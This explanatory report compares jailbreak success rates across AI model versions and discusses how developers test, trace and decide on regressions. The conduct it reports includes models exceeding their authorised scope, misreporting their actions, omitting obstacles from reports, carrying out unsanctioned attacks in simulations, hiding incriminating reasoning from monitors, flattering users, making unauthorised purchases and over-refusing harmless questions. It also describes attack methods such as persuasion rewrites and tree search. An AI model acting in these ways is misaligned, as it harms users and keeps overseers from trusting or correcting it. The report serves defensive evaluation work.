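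Persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the rise in successes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Its successes went from 33 to 597, while those of tree search went from 393 to 685. The requests fall into 55 subcategories, and results within a subcategory are probably alike. If the correlation within subcategories (*ρ* in the design effect formula) is 0.1, the 7,826 requests give about as much information as 520 independent ones. The rise under persuasion is still 7.2 ± 2.4 points, which luck can't explain. The rise under tree search, 3.7 ± 3.1 points, is much less certain.

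Fable 5.1 did worst on requests that an attacker can pass off as professional or creative work. Attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time for psychological manipulation and 31.7% for white-collar crime. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5 was the most secure of the three overall but the worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded.

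Franco also tried ready-made disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, on the two older models. Out of about 47,000 attempts on each, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. A comparison that used only these disguises would have made both models look almost unbreakable.

### Where the empty replies came from

Many of the attacks got no reply, especially from Fable 5. An empty reply can't be harmful, so it lowers the attack success rate. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a reply.

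| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among replies, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| ASR among replies, tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The three models now look similar under tree search, but under persuasion Fable 5.1 still breaks about 14 times as often as Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under search came mostly from declining to answer, and that the persuasion result is a real regression.

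The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The calculation leaves out attempts that returned nothing but counts written refusals such as "I can't help with that", so it doesn't show how each model behaves once it engages with a request. The remaining attempts also cover different requests for each model, and the requests that drew no reply were probably among the most obviously dangerous.

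The empty replies also can't be credited to the model itself, because Fable 5's classifiers may have blocked some requests before they reached it. Franco also used a gateway, an intermediary service that could have added its own filters or errors, and doesn't say which of these produced the empty replies. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 answer some security questions that Fable 5's filters had blocked, so the drop in empty replies from 44% to 24% may partly reflect looser filters.

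The cybersecurity results suggest that filters account for much of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. Tree search succeeded 83 times against Opus 4.8 in this category but only 4 times against Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity and biology questions, most of which were presumably harmless. The small number of successes against Fable 5 also suggests that the gateway did not pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, because more of them would then have succeeded.

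Excluding cybersecurity doesn't change the overall order. The combined rates are then 5.4% for Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Fable 5 and 8.9% for Fable 5.1. A customer who uses the models through a similar gateway can reasonably use the original rates, because an empty reply protects the customer whatever produced it. But the results can't show how much of Fable 5's security came from its training.

### Lenient and strict grading

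Franco kept every grader's verdict, so it is possible to see what happens when fewer than four of the five need to agree.

| Graders who must call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

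Fable 5 is the most secure under every rule. Opus 4.8 is slightly less secure than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but more secure under the stricter rules.

One explanation is that Fable 5.1's harmful replies were more clearly harmful, and another is that the graders saw a different selection of replies. For the tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used a different scorer to flag possible successes. The graders confirmed 94% of the replies it flagged, compared with 54% of those flagged for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Fable 5. If the new scorer flagged only clear cases, there were few doubtful Fable 5.1 replies for a lenient rule to count as successes. Franco's data can't distinguish between the two explanations, so any ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 should state which rule was used.

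The graders may also have been too strict about some replies. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's persuasion results and found that roughly a fifth of the replies graded as successful attacks began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. In one, the model called the request emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the attacker still gets the tactics. That is defensible, but a leaflet for victims of abuse might contain the same list. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, and nobody has checked a large sample of its replies by hand.

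### A different attacker

The most serious problem is that the attacker changed along with the model. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed as the attacker. Fable 5.1 was tested some months later against a similarly modified version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Nobody ran the new attacker against Fable 5, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

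Franco gives three reasons to think that the attacker doesn't explain the whole rise. The first is that a better attacker should improve both kinds of attack about equally, whereas the rise was much larger for persuasion. But a better writer could help persuasion more, because a single rewrite without feedback depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for weak writing with more tries. Franco also says that the gap under tree search was "exactly zero" once empty replies were left out, but the published rates are 9.74% and 12.07%.

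The second reason is that tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 on child safety, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. This shows that the model improved in that category, but the attacker could have improved as well. The third and most persuasive reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. If the model hadn't changed, the new attacker would have to be about 18 times as successful at persuasion as the old one to explain the result, which seems unlikely for two such similar models.

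Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. That seems right for persuasion, but for tree search, a modestly better attacker could account for the whole difference.

### Child safety

The total number of successes on child safety, one of Fable 5's weakest categories, barely changed in Fable 5.1, going from 77 to 75. Successes under tree search fell from 76 to 41, which Franco takes as evidence that developers can fix a specific weakness, but persuasion successes rose from 1 to 34.

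The shift between the two attacks still matters because an attacker who used to need software to run a search can now sometimes succeed with one well-written message.

### Fable 5.1's mixed record

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, partly support the persuasion result. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A persuasion attack is also a single message. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, one of the model's relative weaknesses was accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Many of the successful requests in Franco's test relied on a similar pretence.

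These tests didn't use Franco's attacker, gateway or graders, so they make it more likely that the model really became easier to persuade, but they don't support a threefold or eighteenfold increase.

The same release improved resistance to indirect prompt injection, according to the commentary. Mythos 5 had already achieved the best result yet on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, as Anthropic reported at its launch. Someone who runs an agent that reads strangers' emails may therefore have good reason to upgrade from Fable 5 to the 5.1 model, while someone who runs a public chatbot should test it against persuasion first.

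### Four generations of Gemma

The other detailed study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), attacked one model from each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with public weights. Because the weights are public, there are no hidden filters and no doubt about which model replied.

Mitra used an evolutionary search that starts from 400 harmful requests and combines them with six strategies, such as role-play or impersonating an authority, and six ways of encoding the text, including no encoding. The program changes and recombines these attacks over 200 rounds. It sorts them into a grid by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and keeps the best attack found for each cell. The ASR is the share of these saved attacks that produce harmful replies. It therefore measures how many kinds of attack work after a long search, and isn't comparable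 with Franco's rates.

The search involves chance, so Mitra ran it three times on each model.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in billions of parameters | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Average ASR | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across runs | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| ASR for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| ASR for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

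Gemma 3 was the easiest to break and Gemma 4 the hardest. The attack success rate was higher in every run on Gemma 3 than in any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was also the first of the four to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign this required may have disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 accepts images too, and changes in training data or in the models' abilities could also explain the result.

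### Why three runs are too few

Mitra describes the pattern as "directional" and doesn't claim statistical significance, because three runs per model are too few to establish it. The study used a permutation test, which measures how often shuffling the results between two models would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

Comparing Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 involves six results, three from each. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three:

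C(6, 3) = 20

If the models were equally secure, each of the 20 ways to split the six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. In the two most extreme splits, one model has all three of the highest results. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however large the gap between the models. Four runs per model would lower the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03, and five would lower it to 2/252, or about 0.008. Mitra recommends at least five runs per model.

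Mitra also sent the 400 original requests to each model without evolving them, which gave stronger statistical evidence. The ASR was 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 11.3% for Gemma 3, or about 21 and 45 successes. Even if no request succeeded against both models, the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.005, and any overlap would make it lower, so the difference on those requests is unlikely to be due to chance. But these were plain requests, so the results mostly measure refusals and are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

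A bigger concern is that the grader, Llama-3.1-8B, was a small model. When a larger model checked 46 replies that the grader had labelled harmful, their labels matched on only 34, including 18 of 21 for cybercrime and 6 of 9 for misinformation. Gemma 3's high misinformation score is therefore less reliable than its cybercrime score.

### What the Gemma revision corrected

Mitra published a revised version in November 2026 that changed three things.

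The paper's first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which gave success rates of 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% for the four model generations. The revision also requires the reply to be harmful, which cuts the rates by half to two thirds but doesn't change the models' ranking.

The original p-values, 0.030 and 0.032, were impossible for three runs per model and came from a programming error. Computers round decimals, so adding the same three results in a different order can give a slightly different total. The program used a strict comparison, so it failed to count some shuffles that recreated the original groups.

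The third correction concerns whether Gemma 4 had become more secure in general or had only learned to resist old attacks. Mitra replayed the attacks saved from each generation on the other three. Under the old rule, attacks from other generations got past Gemma 4's refusals 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 44% to 52% for Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, which made Gemma 4's improvement look broad. Under the new rule, these attacks produced harmful replies 1.4% to 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4 and no more than 7.9% of the time on any generation. Gemma 4 still did best, but because attacks rarely carried over to any model, Mitra now treats this as weaker evidence of a general improvement.

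The low transfer rates also show that a fixed attack set can be badly misleading. Attacks evolved against Gemma 2 had an ASR of 19.0% on that model and at most 6.7% on Gemma 3. A tester who only replayed them would have reported a large improvement, even though attacks from a new search succeeded against Gemma 3 far more often than the replayed ones.

### Older attacks on newer models

The same problem affects some of the evidence that models are improving. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescored 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, with each method applied to 60 harmful questions (660 attacks). Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family.

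Their main contribution is a grader that divides a reply into pieces, discards those irrelevant to the original question, and checks whether the rest answer it completely. On 330 replies labelled by people, the grader was right 97% of the time, and the smaller version that scored the 12 models was right 95% of the time. None of the 330 replies contained a stock refusal, but the grader's published error rates suggest that only about 73 gave the attacker a complete answer. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the number of successes more than fourfold.

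This strict rule makes the downward trend more convincing in one respect. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted a complicated jailbreak only because they couldn't follow it. Newer models usually follow instructions better, so they should be more able to give a complete answer, but the ASR still fell.

The choice of attacks biases the comparison the other way, making newer models look more secure. Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini whenever a method needed a model to develop its prompts, so the attacks suited older models. The labelled replies all came from GPT-4o-mini, so the grader's accuracy on the other 11 models is unknown. The study is good evidence that well-known jailbreaks work less often on newer models, but weaker evidence that newer models are harder for a determined attacker to break.

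An earlier study, *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026), found the opposite trend for Llama. It used four attack methods with 500 prompts each. The results first appeared in 2025 and the models are now old, but the pattern is still instructive.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 77% → 57% | 1% → 56% | 83% → 71% |
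| Automatically varied templates | 16% → 89% | 35% → 41% | 39% → 44% |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules | 12% → 28% | 15% → 30% | 30% → 15% |
| Requests nested in stories | 52% → 77% | 61% → 75% | 95% → 52% |

Wei and colleagues write that Llama 2 was safer than Llama 3.1 across all the attacks, but in their results the smaller Llama model became more resistant to ciphers. Their broader conclusion that newer versions aren't consistently safer is well supported. They suggest that Meta, which makes Llama, may have traded some safety for helpfulness.

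The largest regression was much smaller when the models were used with Llama Guard, a program that screens prompts and replies. With this filter, the success rate of the varied templates rose only from 7% to 17% between the two smaller Llama models.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra cover both old and new attacks. The choice of attacks may partly explain the rise in refusals of hacking jailbreaks described earlier, from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

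OpenAI says its fixed jailbreak set contains prompts from automated attackers that it instructed to break earlier GPT models, so lower scores for those models are "expected". If the hacking figures come from that set, as seems likely, the test favored Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to train Astra, but that attacker also targeted the older models.

A second, fairer test uses automated attackers that converse with each model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI had not trained Astra against these attackers, which differed considerably from the ones it did use. Astra again did better than earlier models. This result is better evidence of a real improvement than the larger-sounding change on the fixed set, because the attackers could look for each model's own weaknesses.

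On an external benchmark of 1,810 prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan, the attack success rate with 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI says the Astra snapshot had safeguards enabled but doesn't say the same of Sol, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards. Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with results from the smaller Gray Swan set described earlier.

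Greater caution doesn't seem to explain Astra's gains. OpenAI reports that the model refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling more harmful ones safely. Outside testers may find this harder to check because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. Someone who sends thousands of attacks from one account could be flagged and unknowingly test this stricter behaviour.

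### Text, images and languages

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models that accept both text and images. Red-teamers had written 363 attacks for an earlier study, each in a text version and a version with an image. Ford and colleagues sent the attacks to the newer models in English and in Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies for harm.

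The reported attack success rate fell in three of the four families. But the earlier study used only English, while the figures for the newer models average English and Spanish results. Three of the four newer models were no easier to break in Spanish than in English, and two of those were much harder, so the average exaggerates some of the improvements.

| Older → newer model | Older, English | Newer, both languages | Newer, English |
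|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 41.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 33.4% | 31.2% |

In English alone, the ASR still falls in three families, but GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1. The net change is small because the ASR fell from 30.1% to 17.7% for text attacks but rose from 8.4% to 18.6% for image attacks. Claude's ASR changed in the same directions but by less, falling from 14.3% to 11.6% for text and rising from 7.0% to 10.9% for images.

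Stricter raters could have raised the image scores, but they would have raised the text scores too. The attacks were also old, which should have helped the newer models. The rise for GPT-5 is therefore probably a real regression. Ford and colleagues suggest that Claude may have reached a floor for simple attacks like these, but its average stayed level partly because the changes for text and images offset each other.

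Language can change which model looks safest to deploy. Among the newer models, Pixtral Large was the easiest to break in English and Qwen Omni was the easiest in Spanish. Since nobody tested the older models in Spanish, the study can't show whether any of the four families improved for Spanish speakers.

### Long trends, point releases and categories

Over several years, the best-defended models have become harder to break. The most convincing evidence comes from attackers who could adapt to each model, as in OpenAI's conversations with Astra and AISI's timing of human experts. The trend doesn't hold for every family, as Llama shows, and it doesn't mean that each release improves on the last. Gemma 4 was more secure than Gemma 1 despite the setback with Gemma 3. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than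 the October version of GPT-5 Instant. A developer could truthfully call GPT-5.2 Instant an improvement or a regression, depending on which older model it was compared with.

Point releases can make a model less secure. Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant are two examples, and OpenAI also reported jailbreak regressions for GPT-5.5 Instant and, in November 2026, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have little reason to invent regressions in their own products, so these reports are credible. Two models in the same release can also change in opposite directions. On the same jailbreak test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its own.

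No one knows how often a new version is less secure than the previous one, because developers choose which tests to publish and researchers have more reason to write about a surprising regression than about no change. The published cases show that a customer shouldn't assume a point release is safe, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to be worse.

The best-supported finding is that success rates for different categories of attack change in different directions. Cybercrime attacks on Gemma almost stopped working between the third and fourth generations, while misinformation remained a serious weakness. Image attacks on GPT models became more successful as text attacks became less successful. A stronger attacker or a harsher grader would usually move all the scores in the same direction, so a fault in the test could more easily explain a change in the average than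 these opposite changes.

Retesting only the weaknesses found in the previous version is risky. Tree search attacks had exposed a child safety weakness in Fable 5. A tester who repeated only that check on Fable 5.1 would have found that the attacks succeeded about half as often, but would have missed that persuasion attacks succeeded more often in every other category.

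## Catching a regression and deciding what to do about it

Customers were already using Fable 5.1 when Franco measured its weakness to persuasion. A developer has several earlier chances to find such a regression, the first during training.

### Tests during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Running a short set of attacks on each checkpoint shows roughly when the model's resistance fell, while the developer can still go back to the last good copy. OpenAI added a check at this stage for GPT-6 Astra, requiring models based on it to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then restricting their use for a period. Those tests covered conduct, but developers could require models to pass attack tests in the same way.

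Later training can undo a good early result, and frequent testing produces flukes. If a developer runs independent tests at a 5% significance threshold on 20 checkpoints that are all as secure as the predecessor, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured attack success rate (ASR) tends to make the model look more secure than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 5%, and each faces 400 prompts. If their scores vary independently, the best of the ten will typically score about 3.3%. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts before comparing it with the predecessor.

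### Old attacks and new ones

Once a developer has a release candidate, it can rerun every attack that worked on earlier models, as OpenAI does with past jailbreaks. This catches old weaknesses that have returned but gives little information about new ones.

Developers also drop old tests. With Astra, OpenAI retired two sets of prompt injections because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored only 56.1% on one set, so that set would still reveal a regression to that level in a new version. Rerunning stored prompts takes little effort, so developers have good reason to keep using saturated sets internally even after they stop appearing in system cards.

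Fresh red-teaming looks for unrecorded weaknesses, and its results depend heavily on who does it. When outside groups attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AISI needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions and about two days to extend the jailbreak to longer agent tasks. Two other groups found nothing, so a developer that had hired only those two might have concluded that the release was secure.

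### Limited release

A developer can then release the model to a few users first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview and continued testing with partners while it prepared a wider release. Business customers had no access to GPT-6 Astra until an administrator switched it on, according to The Next Web (2026).

Limited releases are good at revealing problems that ordinary users run into, such as over-refusal or an agent that fails in a customer's software. They are poor at revealing security regressions because few early users are attackers, and a preview for trusted partners may attract none. Suppose the 1% of users who get the new version start 100,000 conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. At ten attempts a day, the developer would need nearly two weeks to collect the roughly 125 attempts required to detect a rise in the ASR from 10% to 20%, even if it knew the old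 rate exactly and recognised every attempt and every success.

### Monitoring real use

After release, monitoring can reveal attacks that no tester thought of. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI also scans some conversations and looks for suspicious patterns across several of them.

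Monitoring finds a problem only after users have been exposed to it, and it misses any attack that also evades the monitor. Changes in the number of alerts are hard to interpret too. For example, alerts may rise after a launch because attackers are curious about the new model.

Flag counts may also fall because the new model's written reasoning reveals less. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, which could explain some of the drop. A monitor that relies on reasoning to detect attacks would have the same weakness, so it helps to check a sample of both versions' actions directly.

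### Tracing the cause

When a test shows a regression, the developer should first rule out explanations that are easy to check. It should start by repeating the measurement with the same settings, since the test may have been set up incorrectly. OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. If the regression persists, the next step is to regrade both versions' replies.

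The developer can then split the results by subject and by type of attack. If role-play attacks succeed more often on every subject, the new version has probably become worse at recognizing harmful requests presented as role-play. If every type of attack succeeds more often on fraud but not on other subjects, its refusals about fraud have probably weakened.

GPT-5.2 Instant shows why the split matters. OpenAI traced the model's jailbreak regression partly to grader errors and otherwise to requests for help with illicit activities. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that the model also refused fewer requests for mature content. Someone who saw only the average might have blamed that change for the lower score.

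Comparing checkpoints narrows down when the model's resistance to attacks fell. If it fell somewhere in the last 16 stages of training, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half contains the drop, and repeating this finds the stage in four tests in total. The method assumes that resistance fell once and did not recover.

Finding the stage where a regression appeared may not identify a single cause. Before the GPT-4o update described below, OpenAI tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It later concluded that the changes may have caused the regression together. To investigate such a case, a developer can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, though this takes far more compute than rerunning a test.

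If the regression appeared in the finished product, the developer also needs to separate the model from its safeguards. Suppose the ASR rose from 2% to 5% when both changed. The developer runs the two missing combinations:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| New model | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Nearly all of the rise comes from the new safeguards, so retraining the model would be a waste of time. Evaluators should also run both models with the safeguards off. SecureBio did this with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and found a loss of refusals that the full product had hidden.

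### Deciding with a margin set in advance

Suppose a developer writes down a non-inferiority rule before testing a candidate. In each attack category, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in ASR must be below 2 percentage points. If a category fails, the developer may add a safeguard and repeat the test with it on. If the category still fails, the developer holds the release.

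The developer then sends both versions 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 jailbreaks about fraud.

| | Predecessor | Candidate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6.0% | 2.0% | −4.0 ± 1.4 |
| Fraud jailbreaks | 4.0% | 9.0% | +5.0 ± 1.7 |

The candidate is much better at resisting prompt injection, but the rise for fraud is well outside the margin. An average of the two categories would show a rise of only half a point, which is why the rule applies to each category separately. What happens next depends on what the developer finds:

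| Finding | Change in ASR for fraud | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| People reread the replies, and 47 of the candidate's 90 "successes" were safe | +0.3 ± 1.1 | Ship |
| The regression is real, but a new filter stops 60 of the 90 successful attacks | −1.0 ± 1.3 | Ship with the filter |
| The filter stops those attacks, but an adaptive attacker gets around it | +3.5 ± 1.7 | Hold |

In the last row, the same adaptive attacker, with the same budget for each product, broke 40 requests on the predecessor and 75 on the candidate. Replaying the original attacks would have missed this increase, because the developer built the filter with those attacks in mind. The developer should also check how many harmless questions about fraud the filter blocks, and set a limit for that in advance too.

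Holding the release leaves users with a model that fails to resist 6% of prompt injections, instead of 2%. If attackers try 10,000 prompt injections and 1,000 fraud jailbreaks a month, shipping the candidate without a filter would prevent about 400 hijacked assistants and allow about 50 more answers that help with fraud. That might be worthwhile if most of the hijackings do serious damage and the fraud advice is easy to find elsewhere.

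A fixed margin can give the wrong answer. But someone who has already seen the results, with a launch date approaching, can usually find a reason to accept the regression. A sensible compromise is to allow an exception only if a named person approves it in writing and states the expected harm of granting it and of refusing it.

Developers also have to apply margins to imperfect measurements. The ASR of GPT-5.2 Instant on known jailbreaks was 9.8 points higher than its predecessor's. That rise would fall within a 2-point margin only if grader errors accounted for about 80% of it. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the remaining regression for future updates.

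### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately.

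This was a regression in how the model behaves while carrying out ordinary tasks, which is what both evaluations cover. They don't show that it had become easier to jailbreak or hijack. The cancellation covered only Astra, and OpenAI published a system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November even though jailbreak resistance had regressed, after adjusting what the model refuses. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Refusing a wider range of requests leaves attackers with less to gain, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining refusals harder to overcome. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which sounds similar to one of the failings that stopped GPT-6.1. The later model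 may have failed less badly, or OpenAI may have judged that its overall record was good enough. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't show where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it in advance.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) supports the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI cancelled the model just before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. A company under such pressure might decide differently next time, and a competitor might not hold a model back at all. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. The developer would still have to do the early testing, since it has the checkpoints, but an outside body could set the margin so that the developer wouldn't be tempted to move it.

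Holding back a new version also leaves the old one in use. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, a problem the cancellation did not address. OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so its fix has to come from later stages of training or from safeguards.

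### Fable 5 and its system prompt

Claude Fable 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This too was a regression in conduct, because the users in the tests are people in distress rather than attackers. Anthropic chose to release the model with a safeguard, a changed system prompt on claude.ai that dealt with most of the problem. With that prompt, Fable 5 handled 96% of the self-harm test conversations in line with Anthropic's policy, compared with 85% for the best earlier result.

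The new version was therefore an improvement for someone using claude.ai. But the system prompt applies only to claude.ai. A company that builds a companion app through the API has to write its own instructions, and without suitable ones it gets the model with the regression.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release.

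Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, along with the update's other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, most signs suggested that people liked the new model. The trial was very unlikely to reveal that the model flattered users too much, because it measured whether they were pleased.

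Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions, and would add tests for flattery.

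A trial with ordinary users would be just as unsuitable for catching a jailbreak regression, because most participants would never attempt a jailbreak and those who succeeded might well give the answer a thumbs-up. When an experienced red-teamer says that a candidate seems easier to manipulate but the fixed attack set shows no change, the red-teamer may be wrong. The GPT-4o case suggests that the developer should still write a test for the suspected weakness and run it on both versions before launch.

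### Patching with a safeguard

The best argument for adding a safeguard is speed. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night, and retraining would have taken much longer. A safeguard is also easy to test, because the developer can run the same attacks with it on and off, and the developer can remove it if it causes trouble. Retraining can create a new weakness while fixing another, so the developer has to repeat the whole comparison afterward.

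The disadvantage is that the model stays weak wherever the safeguard is missing. OpenAI measured this in simulated office work by running each model with and without a policy telling it when to stop and ask the user for approval. Models sometimes made purchases without permission or disclosed private data. These tests measure conduct, but the policy works like any other safeguard written into a model's instructions.

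| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 |
| Harmful outcomes with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 |

The policy is only a few paragraphs of text, but it cut Sol's harmful outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. A company that builds its own agent on Sol without the policy gets the 18.8% rate of harmful outcomes. Astra behaves almost as well without the policy as with it, because OpenAI trained the caution into the model.

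The policy also hides about two thirds of the difference between the two models. If the newer model had been the weaker one, a developer who tested only with the policy on would have greatly underestimated the regression.

People can also forget why a safeguard was added while it is still in place. Anthropic loosened some of its cybersecurity filters between versions so that customers could look for bugs in their own code. If a filter compensates for a weakness in the model, loosening it exposes that weakness again, even if there is a good commercial reason for the change. If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the filter from the day it is released.

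On balance, it is reasonable to ship a model with a safeguard if its regression is confined to one category and the safeguard is present everywhere the developer offers the model. The developer should keep testing the model with the safeguard off, and treat the weakness as unrepaired until the model passes. Holding the release is usually safer if the regression spans many categories or if other companies will run the model on their own servers.

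### What customers can do

A customer who uses a model through an API can't see its checkpoints or switch off its safeguards, but can choose when to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic offer fixed snapshots of their models, and a customer who requests one by its full name won't be moved to a new model without warning. Providers eventually retire snapshots, so this only gives the customer time to test the replacement.

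Before upgrading, the customer should run its own attack suite on both versions while both are still available. The suite should use the customer's real system prompt and tools, and include both attacks that have already caused trouble and harmless requests that resemble attacks. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' emails, for example, could plant instructions in 200 test emails and add 200 ordinary emails about fraud and stolen cards. If the new version resists more of the planted instructions but stops helping people whose cards have been stolen, the bank can change its prompt before switching. Many attacks from one account can look like abuse, so the customer should check the provider's rules before testing.

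The provider can change the safeguards around a fixed snapshot, such as a filter, at any time without changing the snapshot's name, as happened when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Customers who need stable behaviour therefore have to watch for changes even if they never upgrade.

### Detecting silent changes

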